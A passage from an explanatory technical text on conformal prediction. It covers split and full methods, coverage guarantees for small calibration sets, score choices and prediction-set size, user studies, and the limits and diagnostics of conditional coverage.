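The original version of the method, full conformal prediction, has no separate calibration set. For each candidate answer, it adds the new input with that answer to the data, retrains the model on all n + 1 cases, and scores each one. It keeps the candidate unless the new case's score is among the highest. When the candidate is the true answer, the new case has had the same influence on training as every other case, so the rank argument applies again, provided the training procedure does not depend on the order of the data.

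Full conformal prediction uses every case for both training and calibration. Split conformal prediction divides the cases between the two, which leaves fewer for training the model and fewer for setting the threshold, and this can make the intervals wider. The loss is negligible when 1,000 images are set aside from a million, but it matters for a clinic with 200 labelled scans.

In most applications, however, the choice between the full and split methods depends on computation. With the full method, a camera that processes 30 frames a second with four possible labels would have to retrain its network 120 times a second. If the answer is a number, there are infinitely many candidates to try, although shortcuts exist for some models, such as linear regression. The split method needs only one run of the model and a few comparisons for each new case.

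Splitting also gives a stronger guarantee for the particular dataset a team has. Angelopoulos and colleagues constructed a score for which there is nearly an α chance of drawing a dataset on which full conformal prediction has zero coverage. Average coverage over datasets is still at least 1 − α, because coverage on the other datasets is high enough to compensate. They describe the score as highly degenerate, and sensible scores may well behave much better. But no general theorem rules out such a case for full conformal prediction, whereas one does for split conformal prediction if the cases are independent.

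### One calibration set, one threshold

The 90% coverage is partly an average over calibration sets, but a deployed camera has only one. If the frames in that set happened to be easy, the threshold is too low and stays too low until someone recalibrates it.

How far the coverage can stray has an exact answer when the cases are independent and the scores are continuous, so that ties do not occur. The realised coverage, meaning the coverage over an endless stream of new cases with the threshold held fixed, is the share of all future scores that lie at or below the threshold. Replace each score by its percentile among all future scores. The percentiles of n independent cases are n random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the realised coverage is the k-th smallest of them. Its distribution is

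realised coverage ~ Beta(k, n + 1 − k)

Beta distributions are a standard family on the interval from 0 to 1. This one has mean k/(n + 1), which agrees with the rank proof.

For ten calibration cases and an α of 0.1, k is 10, so the threshold is the highest of the ten scores. The realised coverage falls below 85% only if all ten scores come from the lowest 85% of the distribution, which has a probability of 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%. The probability of coverage below 80% is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If 100 hospitals each calibrated the same model on ten of their own images, their average coverage would be about 91%, which meets the 90% guarantee, but about 20 of them would have coverage below 85%.

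*A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, by Klaus-Rudolf Kladny and colleagues, tested this with a model that sorts microscope images of colon tissue into nine tissue types. The researchers trained the model on 10,000 images and divided the rest into two parts. They split one part into many small calibration sets and used the other to measure the coverage each set produced, with a target of 90%. Of the calibration sets with ten images, 19% gave a coverage below 85%, almost exactly as the formula predicts. None of the sets with 200 images did, although the Beta distribution still puts the chance at about 1.5%.

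The usual guarantee would apply directly if a clinic drew a new calibration set before each round of use, but clinics calibrate once or rarely. Saying that "the guarantee holds for any sample size" is correct, but it can lead a team to calibrate on ten patients.

Larger calibration sets reduce the spread in coverage, but halving it takes four times as many cases, because the standard deviation is roughly the square root of α(1 − α)/n. With 100 calibration cases and a 90% target, Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues found that about 46% of calibrated models fall below 90% coverage and about 10% fall below 86%. With 1,000 cases, which Angelopoulos and Bates consider sufficient for most purposes, they report that coverage typically lies between 88% and 92%.

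Calibration sets can also be small when the full dataset is large. Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues work on models that replace slow aerodynamic simulations. The models' error differs across regions of an aircraft, so an engineer who wants a valid interval for each region has to calibrate each one separately, and some regions have only a few data points.

Some of this variation is normal when testing a calibrated model. If a team calibrates on 100 cases, tests on another 100 and measures 87% coverage instead of 90%, the shortfall is unremarkable, because the calibration and test sets each contribute a standard deviation of about three percentage points. To check the code for bugs, Angelopoulos and Bates advise shuffling the pooled data into new calibration and test sets at least 100 times and checking that the average coverage is close to the target. This average doesn't show how far the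 coverage of the one deployed threshold is from the target.

### A guarantee for the set actually used

The remedy is to ask for more confidence in the one calibration set. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, proved that split conformal prediction already provides a guarantee of this kind. In the form that Colombo (2026), in *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors*, gives it, for any margin γ,

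P(realised coverage ≥ 1 − α − γ) ≥ 1 − exp(−2nγ²)

The outer probability is over the draw of the calibration set. This is a calibration-conditional guarantee, in which the user chooses both the coverage level and the confidence of achieving it. With 1,000 calibration cases and 95% confidence, γ is 0.039, so a nominal coverage of 90% becomes a guarantee of at least 86.1%. With ten cases, γ is 0.39 and the guaranteed coverage falls to 51%.

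The formula is convenient but crude. Vovk also gave an exact version based on the binomial distribution, which is equivalent to using the Beta distribution. For ten cases, the exact version gives 74% instead of 51%.

A team that wants to reach 90% coverage reliably can run the method at a stricter error level, which means picking a higher score from the sorted list as the threshold. Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues search for the lowest position in the list that reaches a minimum coverage with a stated confidence, and have released software for this. *Conformal Tradeoffs* (2026) describes a similar rule called Small-Sample Beta Correction. The table compares the standard threshold with one that gives at least 90% realised coverage with 95% confidence, calculated from the Beta distribution.

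| Calibration cases | Standard position in the sorted list | Average coverage | Position for 95% confidence | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 27th | 90.0% | 29th | 96.7% |
| 100 | 91st | 90.1% | 96th | 95.0% |
| 1,000 | 901st | 90.0% | 916th | 91.5% |

As the last column shows, a team with 100 cases has to aim for an average coverage of 95% to be reasonably sure of 90%, which makes its sets larger or its intervals wider. With 1,000 cases the increase is small. With fewer than 29, the team has to include every answer, because even the highest calibration score could be too low. The standard method needs only nine cases. A team that cannot use the larger sets can lower the minimum coverage or the confidence, which at least puts the concession on record.

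Kladny and colleagues consider this guarantee meaningful only for very large calibration sets. That seems too pessimistic for a 90% target, where a few hundred cases already give a usable result. Their criticism fits better for Vovk's simple formula, which requires well over 150 cases at this target and confidence, and for clinics that need a separate threshold for each rare disease.

Even when realised coverage is exactly 90% in the long run, the share of correct sets over the next 50 patients could easily be 84% or 96%. A variant of the rule in *Conformal Tradeoffs* chooses the threshold so that the share of correct sets over a stated number of future cases meets the target with the stated confidence.

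### Independence, and how many cases there really are

The calibration-conditional guarantee requires independent cases from one source, which is a stronger assumption than the exchangeability used in the rank proof. Suppose we shuffle 20 cards numbered 1 to 20, then treat the first 19 as calibration scores and the last as the new score. The cards are exchangeable, so the last card has a 90% probability of being no higher than the 18th smallest of the others. But the first 19 cards determine the last one, so the coverage for this calibration set is zero if the last card is 19 or 20, and 100% otherwise. A larger pack would not help, because the calibration cards would still determine the last card.

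Real data are rarely as extreme, but the n in these formulas is easy to overstate. Treating 10,000 video frames from ten drives as independent cases would give an uncertainty in coverage of a fraction of a percentage point, even though the evidence about new drives comes from only ten drives.

### A misreading in safety certification

Vovk's theorem bounds, with stated confidence, how often a prediction set contains the new case. Several groups in control engineering have used it to certify that a system is safe, but Coppola and Mazo (2025) argue in *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals* that three such papers misread it. A certifier wants to know how often the system enters an unsafe state, which is a different quantity from the one the theorem bounds.

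Their counterexample needs only two calibration runs. A run scores 1 if it ends in an unsafe state and 0 if it ends safely, and the true probability of an unsafe run is assumed to be 30%. At a suitable setting, the method predicts "safe" unless both calibration runs were unsafe, in which case it predicts "safe or unsafe". The theorem then guarantees, for instance, a coverage of at least 80% with a confidence of at least 4%. This holds only because both runs are unsafe with a probability of 9%, and the uninformative prediction is then always right. In the other 91% of cases, the method predicts "safe" and is right only 70% of the time. Someone who sees that prediction and concludes, with 4% confidence, that at most 20% of runs are unsafe is wrong, since the true figure is 30%.

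The numbers are deliberately small, but the error does not depend on them. To bound the probability of an unsafe run, Coppola and Mazo recommend a much older tool, the binomial confidence interval. The tester runs the finished system n times, counts the failures, and computes which failure probabilities are compatible with that count.

Vovk points out that his guarantee closely resembles the bound a tester gets from counting errors on held-out data. The tester measures the error rate of a fixed system, whereas a conformal method fixes the error rate and adjusts the size of the sets to meet it. Conformal prediction is therefore useful when an engineer wants to choose a monitor's threshold to meet a stated error rate, but unnecessary when the monitor and threshold are already set and the engineer only wants to know how often the monitor fails.

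## What makes prediction sets large or small

Bellotti and Zhao note that, because the user fixes the coverage in advance, a model has to be judged by the size of its prediction sets. For example, the camera classifier with random scores reached 90% coverage, but its sets were useless.

*Beyond morphological dilation* (Vargas, Rossi and Zuluaga, 2026) examines a common method for outlining tumours in 3D scans, which expands the model's outline until it is likely to cover the whole tumour. If the model misses a separate piece of tumour in some calibration scans, the outline has to grow across healthy tissue to reach it. These cases push the threshold so high that the prediction sets keep their formal coverage but become too large to be useful.

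### Error level, model, data and score

Set size depends on the error level, the model's accuracy, the amount of calibration data and the nonconformity score.

Lowering the error level raises the threshold, which makes the sets larger, and removing the last few errors enlarges them most. In *Raman Spectrum Matching with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2022), a model identified bacteria from the light they scatter. Its first guess was right 83% of the time. Sets averaging two candidates contained the right answer 90% of the time, but reaching 99% took an average of seven. In the remaining errors, the model had ranked the right answer far down its list.

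A more accurate model puts the right answer near the top more often, so the threshold can be stricter.

The amount of calibration data matters most when it is small. The minimum is nine cases at an α of 0.1, 99 at 0.01 and 999 at 0.001. Above the minimum, extra cases mainly reduce the safety margin for a single threshold.

The score is the easiest of the four to change, because a new score requires neither retraining nor more data.

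### Three ways to score a label

Let p_y be the softmax value of label y. The least-ambiguous score, which the earlier camera example used, is

s(x, y) = 1 − p_y

The adaptive score, introduced in 2020, adds up the softmax values of all labels ranked above y, plus a random part of y's own:

s(x, y) = Σ_{j: p_j > p_y} p_j + u · p_y

Here u is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn once for each input. The regularised adaptive score, from 2021, adds a penalty for labels far down the ranking:

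s(x, y) = Σ_{j: p_j > p_y} p_j + u · p_y + λ · max(0, r_y − k)

Here r_y is the rank of label y, k is the number of ranks without a penalty, and λ is the penalty for each rank beyond k.

The table applies all three to the blurred figure at dusk, with u = 0.5, λ = 0.1 and k = 1. The thresholds are invented but could come from a calibration set of 999 frames.

| | Softmax value | Least-ambiguous | Adaptive | Regularised |
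|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Cyclist | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Vehicle | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.09 |
| Clear road | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1.27 |
| Threshold at α = 0.10 | | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Threshold at α = 0.05 | | 0.91 | 0.95 | 1.03 |
| Threshold at α = 0.01 | | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.16 |

At an α of 0.10, the least-ambiguous and regularised scores keep {pedestrian, cyclist}, while the adaptive score also keeps vehicle. At 0.05, the least-ambiguous set also grows to three labels, while the regularised set stays at two. At 0.01, the least-ambiguous and adaptive scores keep all four labels, which doesn't help the car because no label is ruled out, and the regularised score leaves out only clear road. One frame cannot show which score is best, because all three reach the same coverage over many frames, and a score that gives a smaller set on this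 frame may give a larger one on another.

The adaptive score keeps vehicle because it is designed to reach the target coverage on each input. If the softmax values are the true probabilities, {pedestrian, cyclist} contains the right label in 84% of frames like this one. At the 0.90 threshold, the adaptive score adds vehicle whenever u is at most 0.6, which raises coverage for such frames to 0.84 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 90%. The least-ambiguous score leaves coverage at 84% for these frames and offsets the shortfall with higher coverage on easier ones.

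With 1,000 labels, the adaptive score can produce large sets, because the model spreads some probability over hundreds of unlikely labels and the running total may pass through many of them before it reaches the threshold. The penalty in the regularised score keeps most of these labels out. If its weight λ is very large, though, the score depends almost entirely on rank, and all sets are nearly the same size.

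### The smallest possible sets

If the softmax values were the true probabilities, adding a label to an input's prediction set would increase the set's size by one and its coverage by the label's probability. Keeping the most probable labels across all inputs would therefore reach 90% average coverage with the fewest labels, and this requires only one probability cut-off. The least-ambiguous score, named after *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels* (2016), uses this method.

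A stricter aim is to reach the target on every input. *Set-valued classification* (2021) shows that the best set for an input x is then the smallest set γ for which

Σ_{k ∈ γ} p_k(x) ≥ 1 − α

For the dusk frame at 90%, that set has three labels. The adaptive score approximates this solution, so its coverage is more even but its sets contain extra labels.

*Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas, 2026) proves a more general result. Among all methods whose coverage is valid for exchangeable data, the smallest sets on average, for any distribution and any sample size, come from a conformal predictor whose score is one divided by the conditional density of the answer given the input. For labels, this density is the true probability p, and 1/p ranks labels in the same order as 1 − p. The optimal sets are therefore the ones the least-ambiguous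 score would give if the model's probabilities were correct.

Each prediction set corresponds to a hypothesis test. *Fuzzy Prediction Sets* (2025) uses this link to prove that a set has the smallest expected size exactly when its test is the most powerful against candidates drawn uniformly from all possible answers.

No one knows the true probabilities in practice, so engineers can aim for the result these theorems describe but cannot confirm that they have reached it. The problem is harder when the answer consists of several numbers, such as a position in space. According to *Computing High-dimensional Confidence Sets for Arbitrary Distributions* (2025), any provable guarantee of minimal volume must restrict the problem in some way. Its algorithm comes close to the smallest valid ball, but a set of another shape could be much smaller.

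### Intervals that change width

For numerical answers, the absolute-error score gives every input an interval of the same width. A margin of 1.5 metres around the predicted distance to the car ahead may be too wide on a clear day and too narrow in fog.

Conformalised quantile regression, introduced in 2019, lets the width vary. Engineers train a model to predict two values for each input: a lower one, q_lo(x), that the truth should fall below with probability α/2, and an upper one, q_hi(x), that it should exceed with probability α/2. The score measures how far the truth lies outside this range:

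s(x, y) = max(q_lo(x) − y, y − q_hi(x))

If the truth lies inside, the score is negative. With Q as the conformal threshold, the final interval is

C(x) = [q_lo(x) − Q, q_hi(x) + Q]

Suppose the model predicts 38 to 41 metres on a clear day and 25 to 45 metres in fog, and Q is 0.5 metres. The intervals become 37.5 to 41.5 metres and 24.5 to 45.5 metres. If the model's ranges were too wide on the calibration data, Q is negative and the intervals shrink. The correction is the same for all inputs, so the intervals are wider in fog only if the model has learned to predict wider ranges in fog.

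### Recent results for images

In *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers*, Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu (2026) measured how much the model and the use of the data affect the size of prediction sets. They used CLIP, a network that matches images with text and can classify images from the class names alone. Across 11 image datasets, they had an average of 16 labelled images per class for adaptation and calibration, and repeated each test 50 times with the least-ambiguous score.

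| Method | Mean size, α = 0.10 | Median | Mean size, α = 0.05 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without adaptation | 4.8 | 4.5 | 7.9 | 7.3 |
| Split conformal, adapted on half the data | 2.2 | 2.1 | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| Full conformal, adapted on all the data | 2.2 | 1.8 | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| Targeted full conformal | 2.3 | 1.9 | 3.5 | 2.7 |

Adapting the model to each task more than halved the size of the prediction sets at the same coverage. Halving the error level made the adapted models' sets about 50% larger.

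Full conformal prediction, which retrains the model for each candidate label, did not reduce the mean set size compared with the split method. It produced more single-label sets (69% against 64% at α = 0.10) but also larger sets for difficult images. The comparison does not isolate the effect of splitting, because the split method used a slower, more accurate training procedure that would be impractical with full conformal prediction. The researchers estimate that full conformal prediction would take about 500 seconds per image on ImageNet.

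Their targeted version reduces this to about 30 milliseconds. A low-compute conformal predictor based on class names first discards unlikely labels at an error level of 0.5%, and the full method then tests only the remaining labels at an error level of α − 0.5%. The chance of losing the true label in either step is at most the sum of the two levels, α. But the fast training procedure is an approximation, and Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu acknowledge that the formal guarantee no longer holds when they use it. With only four images per class, coverage fell slightly below the target.

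Averages like these can hide very large sets. In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) calibrated an older ImageNet model, which had 82.5% accuracy, at an α of 0.05. Its prediction sets contained at most one label for 13,967 of 25,000 images but more than 100 labels for 1,179 others, even with the regularised score, which is meant to keep sets small. These figures are now mainly of historical interest, though the 2026 results also have long tails of large sets.

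### Radiotherapy doses

When a prediction has many parts, researchers must decide what the set has to cover. A radiotherapy plan assigns a dose to every voxel, or small cube, of the patient's body. Brodeur, Charest and Archambault (2026), in *A First Application of Split Conformal Prediction for Dose Prediction*, trained 16 networks to predict these doses for patients with head and neck cancer. The predictions were off by an average of 2.5 gray (Gy, the unit of absorbed dose), on a scale capped at 80 Gy. They calibrated on 50 patients and tested on 50 others, over 25 random splits.

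Voxels from different patients are not exchangeable, but whole patients plausibly are, so each patient has to contribute a single score. If this score is the patient's largest voxel error, the method guarantees that for at least 90% of patients the intervals cover the true dose in every voxel. If it is the 90th percentile of the patient's voxel errors, the method guarantees that for at least 90% of patients the intervals cover the true dose in at least 90% of the voxels. The table gives the median interval widths in gray.

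| What the intervals must cover | Organs at risk | Tumour target | Rest of the body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every voxel | 56.1 | 45.5 | 43.9 |
| Every voxel, one threshold per region | 36.5 | 24.8 | 43.9 |
| 90% of voxels | 17.9 | 17.9 | 17.7 |
| 90% of voxels, one threshold per region | 15.4 | 8.6 | 19.2 |
| 90% of voxels, scaled by the networks' disagreement | 15.5 | 8.6 | 12.2 |

An interval 56 Gy wide is too wide for planning treatment. It is this wide because a single bad voxel determines a patient's score, and the resulting threshold applies to the whole body. Dividing each error by the disagreement among the 16 networks narrowed the intervals under the 90% rule but widened most of them under the every-voxel rule, because one large error in a voxel where the networks agreed could inflate the threshold. For the organs at risk, the median interval then spanned the full 80 Gy range, which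 is equivalent to a prediction set containing every label.

The narrower intervals have a weaker guarantee, and Brodeur and colleagues warn against treating the difference in width as a gain in efficiency. Under the 90% rule, the uncovered tenth of the voxels could all lie in one vital organ unless each region has its own threshold.

Some of the width also comes from doctors often having several acceptable plans to choose from, rather than from bad predictions. For example, they might spare either the left or the right salivary gland. Intervals that allow for both plans must include high and low doses for each gland, so they also allow high doses to both, which no doctor would accept. The researchers suggest that future work target clinically meaningful properties of the whole plan instead of separate voxels.

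### Fixing the size first

If large sets are useless, a team can fix the size and let the coverage vary. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2025), in *Backward Conformal Prediction*, do this with a ratio called an e-value, which compares a candidate's score with the average score:

E(y) = s(x, y) / [(s_1 + … + s_n + s(x, y)) / (n + 1)]

If the data are exchangeable, the expected value of this ratio for the true label is 1. By Markov's inequality, the ratio reaches 1/α with probability at most α, so keeping all labels with E(y) < 1/α gives coverage of at least 1 − α. The backward method starts from a maximum set size and finds the smallest error level, α̃, at which the set is no larger than that maximum.

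If the score is −log p_y and 999 calibration scores average 0.25, the e-values for the dusk frame are about 2.9 for pedestrian, 4.1 for cyclist, 9.1 for vehicle and 11.1 for clear road. A limit of two labels gives {pedestrian, cyclist} and an α̃ of 1/9.1, or 0.11. A limit of one label gives an α̃ of about 0.25, and a limit of three gives 0.09.

Because α̃ depends on the data, the guarantee uses only its average. Coverage is at least 1 − E[α̃], but this bound holds only approximately, and only when α̃ does not vary much. The method estimates the average by treating each calibration case in turn as if it were new. In tests on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, with prediction sets limited to one, two or three labels, measured coverage was always above the bound.

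Gauthier and colleagues point out that the backward method isn't the easiest option when the limit on set size is fixed. A team can instead take the top two labels for each calibration case and count how often they include the true label. The backward method is worthwhile when the limit varies, for instance if a clinic allows more candidates for unusual patients.

### Whether sets help people decide

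A monitor can use a large set as an alarm, but many proposals show the set to a person who makes the final choice. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) simulates two extreme users. One is an expert who always recognises the right label when it is in the set, so the expert's accuracy equals the coverage. The other guesses at random from the set and does worse as it grows. With 90% coverage and two labels in every set, the expert is right 90% of the time and the guesser 45%. With 99% coverage and four labels, the expert is right 99% of the time and the guesser about 25%. Real users presumably fall between the two, so experiments are needed to find out whether a lower error level helps them.

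*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered randomised trial with 450 paid participants. Participants identified objects in briefly shown photographs, emotions in online comments, or types of names in sentences, choosing from 10 or 20 labels. For each task, 50 people worked without help, 50 saw the model's top three labels, and 50 saw conformal sets with about the same coverage. The conformal sets averaged 1.7 to 2.5 labels.

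On all three tasks, people given conformal sets were more accurate than people given three labels, by a statistically significant margin, but they were not consistently faster. In a follow-up on the emotion task, increasing the average set from 2.49 to 2.77 labels reduced accuracy from 59.1% to 56.9%, though the researchers did not test this difference for significance. The model's first guess was right 67.2% of the time on that task, so people using the sets did worse than the model alone. They also did worse than the model on names, but not on photographs.

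Zhang and colleagues got a less favourable result in a larger and harder task. They asked 600 people to label 16 ImageNet images each, choosing from 1,000 labels. One group had no help, while the others saw the model's first guess with its confidence, its top ten guesses with their confidences, or a conformal set calibrated for 95% coverage. For ordinary images, people with conformal sets were less accurate than people with the top guesses. For images distorted with blur, snow or frost, the sets improved accuracy.

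Set size probably explains much of the disagreement between the two studies. In the second study, the sets for hard but undistorted images averaged 8 labels in one group and 51.5 in another, and few people will search 50 labels carefully. For the distorted images, though, the top ten guesses often missed the right label. In the two hardest groups, the top ten included it for 60% and 20% of the images, while the conformal sets included it for 90% of both and averaged 30 and 91 labels. The coverage guarantee did not apply to these images, so the good coverage was an empirical result for the images chosen. Neither study tested specialists such as radiologists.

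The benefit can also be unequal. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) recruited 600 people for three further tasks: recognising occupations from photographs, occupations from biographies, and emotions from voices. Some participants saw ordinary conformal sets with 90% coverage over all cases. Others saw sets calibrated separately for each age group or gender. Many had considered this approach fairer because it gives every group the same coverage.

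Equalizing coverage across groups widened the gap in how much the sets helped participants. Compared with participants who had no help, those given ordinary sets had 1.34 times the odds of a correct answer on photographs of younger people and 1.08 times the odds on photographs of older people. With sets calibrated separately for each group, the figures were 1.37 and 0.91, so the sets may have made people worse at judging the older group, although that drop was not statistically significant. The gap between the most and least helped groups also widened on the other two tasks.

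This probably happened because the model was less accurate for some groups, which therefore needed larger sets to reach equal coverage. In the photograph task, the largest difference in average set size between groups rose from 0.75 to 3.16 labels. Cresswell and colleagues therefore recommend equalising set sizes instead of coverage, but their data only partly support this. A third method, which fixes the average set size, produced almost identical sizes for men and women in the biography task, yet its benefits were as unequal as those of the separately calibrated sets. Equal sizes would also leave groups for which the model is less accurate with lower coverage, which is a serious drawback if the missing label is the dangerous one.

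## Why average coverage can miss the dangerous cases

A method can reach 90% coverage and still fail on every case where it is needed. Kaur, Jordan and Alaa (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores*, imagine a disease that is easy to diagnose in 90% of patients and hard in the other 10%. The doctor needs help only with the hard patients. If the prediction sets always contain the right diagnosis for easy patients and never for hard ones, coverage is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 90%, exactly on target.

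This 90% is marginal coverage, an average over all patients. Conditional coverage is the stricter requirement that the probability be high enough at each single input x:

P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x) ≥ 1 − α for every x

In practice, errors cluster. Across several image datasets, Kaur and colleagues found that when a classifier's first guess was wrong, coverage fell as the classifier's confidence rose. A monitor that checks the softmax score would also miss these confident errors, because it accepts high-confidence predictions.

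### Why no method can cover every input

Vovk, and Lei and Wasserman in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (2012), proved that no useful method has conditional coverage for every possible data distribution. A method that did would have to include each label in the prediction set with probability at least 1 − α at almost any input that never recurs exactly. For the four-label camera at 90%, the set would contain at least 3.6 labels on average, as many as with random scores. For numerical answers, the set would be infinitely long with probability at least 90%.

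The argument goes roughly as follows.

1. Take an image of an empty road and a label that is plainly wrong for it, such as "vehicle".
2. Imagine a second world that differs from ours only in a tiny region of images around this one, where the true label is always "vehicle".
3. Make the region so small that a calibration set almost never contains an image from it. The calibration data then look the same in both worlds.
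4. In the second world, conditional coverage requires sets in this region to include "vehicle" at least 90% of the time.
5. The method receives the same data in both worlds, so it must include "vehicle" about as often in ours. The same goes for every other label.

Two photographs that differ imperceptibly almost always show the same thing, but a method that makes no assumptions about the data can't use this fact. If engineers assume that the answer changes smoothly with the input, coverage at each input can approach the target as the data grow, but it isn't guaranteed for a calibration set of fixed size. The theorem that rules out useful assumption-free guarantees at each input doesn't apply to inputs that recur exactly, such as the answers to a short yes/no questionnaire, because a team can calibrate on earlier cases with the same answers.

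In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) tried a weaker requirement, such as 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of patients. A crude way to meet it is to run the ordinary method at 99.5%. Errors then affect at most 0.5% of patients, so even if they all fall in one group of 10%, that group's error rate is at most 5%. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do much better. The requirement is hard to meet because "every group" includes absurd ones. Since no two patients are identical, someone could list the patients whose outcomes were extreme and call the list a group. To cover 95% of that group, the intervals must contain extreme outcomes, which makes them very wide for everyone.

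Someone therefore has to choose the groups, and even a sensible choice can be too broad. For example, a group might contain all patients within some distance of a given patient. Barber and colleagues showed that, for methods valid under exchangeability, the same limit applies to such groups when each input has more than about twice as many numbers as there are calibration cases. A camera image with a million pixel values is far above that threshold for 100,000 calibration images, so groups of similar images have to be defined by a few chosen features rather than raw pixels.

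### Calibrating each group separately

The simplest remedy is to sort the calibration cases into groups that don't overlap and compute a threshold for each group from its own scores. The rank proof then holds within each group. To motivate this, Vovk gives the example of a method with a 5% error level that errs on 10% of men and 0% of women, and remarks that both groups might object to calling 5% the probability of error.

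The groups can also be the labels themselves. The method then compares a frame's score for "pedestrian" only with the scores of calibration frames that show pedestrians. This rules out the earlier failure in which sets with 95% coverage leave out every pedestrian. Suppose 50 of 1,000 calibration frames show pedestrians. At an α of 0.1, the pedestrian threshold is the 46th smallest of those 50 scores. If the model is weak on pedestrians, the threshold might be 0.95 instead of the earlier 0.72 for all labels, and a set would include "pedestrian" whenever its softmax value was at least 0.05. The car would overlook fewer pedestrians but brake more often on empty roads.

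Separate calibration also needs more data, because the problems of small calibration sets apply to each group. At an α of 0.01, each group needs at least 99 cases. Vovk's method allows a different error level for each group, so a team could apply the strict limit only to pedestrians.

### Groups that overlap

A frame can be dark, rainy and urban all at once. Ten such yes/no conditions have 1,024 combinations, far too many to calibrate separately. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, solve this by rewriting conditional coverage as a list of averages:

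E[f(X) · (1{Y ∈ C(X)} − (1 − α))] = 0

Here 1{Y ∈ C(X)} is 1 if the set contains the truth and 0 otherwise, and f is a function that gives each input a weight. The equation describes marginal coverage if f is 1 everywhere, and coverage at night if f is 1 at night and 0 by day. If the equation holds for every possible f, the method has conditional coverage, which is impossible to guarantee. But a team can choose a limited family of functions and have the equation hold for all of them.

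To do this, the method replaces the single threshold with a base value plus an adjustment for each group the input belongs to. It fits these numbers by quantile regression, which places the threshold so that about 10% of the scores in each group lie above it. As in full conformal prediction, the fit has to include the new case, with a candidate score in place of the unknown true one. The threshold therefore has to be refitted for each new input, but the network does not, and Gibbs and colleagues give a fast way to update the threshold.

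With m groups and no tied scores, coverage in a group G satisfies

1 − α ≤ coverage in G ≤ 1 − α + m / ((n + 1) · P(G))

where P(G) is the share of cases in the group. Suppose there are 20 groups and one of them contains 5% of cases. With 1,000 calibration cases, the last term is 40 percentage points, so the bound doesn't even exclude sets that contain every answer. With 10,000 cases it is 4 points. A randomised version of the method removes the excess coverage on average. If the threshold has more adjustable numbers than there are calibration cases, the fit passes through every score and the unrandomised method accepts every answer.

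The functions can also be graded weights. Gibbs and colleagues predicted violent crime rates in US communities from demographic data, using 650 communities for calibration. Ordinary split conformal prediction reached 90% coverage overall, but not when they weighted communities by their share of Black, White, Hispanic or Asian residents. Their method reached the target in all these cases. They did not include age or income among the variables for exact coverage. For these, the method instead estimated that coverage would be below 90% in older communities and above 90% in those with high median incomes. For a safety engineer, knowing where coverage falls short may be almost as useful as a guarantee.

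*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) points out two drawbacks: users must specify the family of functions in advance, and the prediction sets can be larger. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends the approach to groups defined by both input and label, such as pedestrians at night. The main term in its error bound shrinks only in proportion to one over the square root of the calibration set's size.

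### Scores that adapt to difficulty

Teams that can't name the groups can use a score that widens the sets for hard inputs, like the adaptive score and conformalised quantile regression described earlier. These scores need no extra calibration data, but how even their coverage is depends on how accurately the model's outputs reflect which inputs are hard for it.

Quantile regression captures noise in the data but not the model's uncertainty in regions with little training data. *CLEAR* (Azizi, Bodik and colleagues, 2025) estimates the two separately and uses data to choose how much weight to give each. On 17 datasets, its intervals were on average 28.3% and 17.5% narrower than those of two baselines that each used only one of the estimates, while coverage stayed at the target. The paper proves conditional coverage only in the limit of unlimited data, and only if the underlying models converge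 to the truth.

Kaur and colleagues focus on confident mistakes. They compute a "trust score" by dividing the distance from an input to the nearest training example of any other class by the distance to the nearest example of the predicted class. A low score suggests that the prediction is wrong. They let the threshold depend on both this score and the model's confidence, which generally made coverage more even. In photographs of skin conditions, the method improved coverage across skin types without being given the skin type. The trust score is a heuristic much like the distance monitors described earlier, but here it only determines which cases get a looser threshold.

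### Testing for uneven coverage

A common check divides the test inputs into clusters, measures coverage in each, and averages how far each result is from the target. This is misleading when clusters are small. Even if true coverage is exactly 90% everywhere, clusters of 25 cases will deviate from it by about five percentage points on average through chance alone. Another check searches many slices of the input space for the one with the worst coverage. It exaggerates problems when data are scarce because some slice will look bad by luck.

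Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, turn the test into a prediction task. They train a classifier to predict, from the input alone, whether the prediction set contains the truth. If conditional coverage holds, no classifier can do better than always answering "90%". Their measure is therefore

excess risk = loss of the constant answer 1 − α, minus loss of the classifier

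The classifier's loss is always measured on cases it was not trained on. In the example of easy and hard patients, always predicting 0.9 gives a squared error of 0.01 on easy patients and 0.81 on hard ones, or 0.09 on average. A classifier that perfectly separates the two groups has an error of zero, so the excess risk is 0.09. With another loss function, the measure estimates the average absolute deviation from the target, which is 18 percentage points here. In a simulation by Braun and colleagues, that deviation was about 7.6 points for a standard conformal method.

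Apart from sampling noise, the measure can only underestimate how uneven coverage is. A clearly positive value shows that coverage is uneven, but a value near zero could mean that coverage is even or that the classifier was too weak to find the pattern. A classifier that finds the pattern could also serve as a monitor, since it identifies the inputs whose prediction sets deserve less trust.

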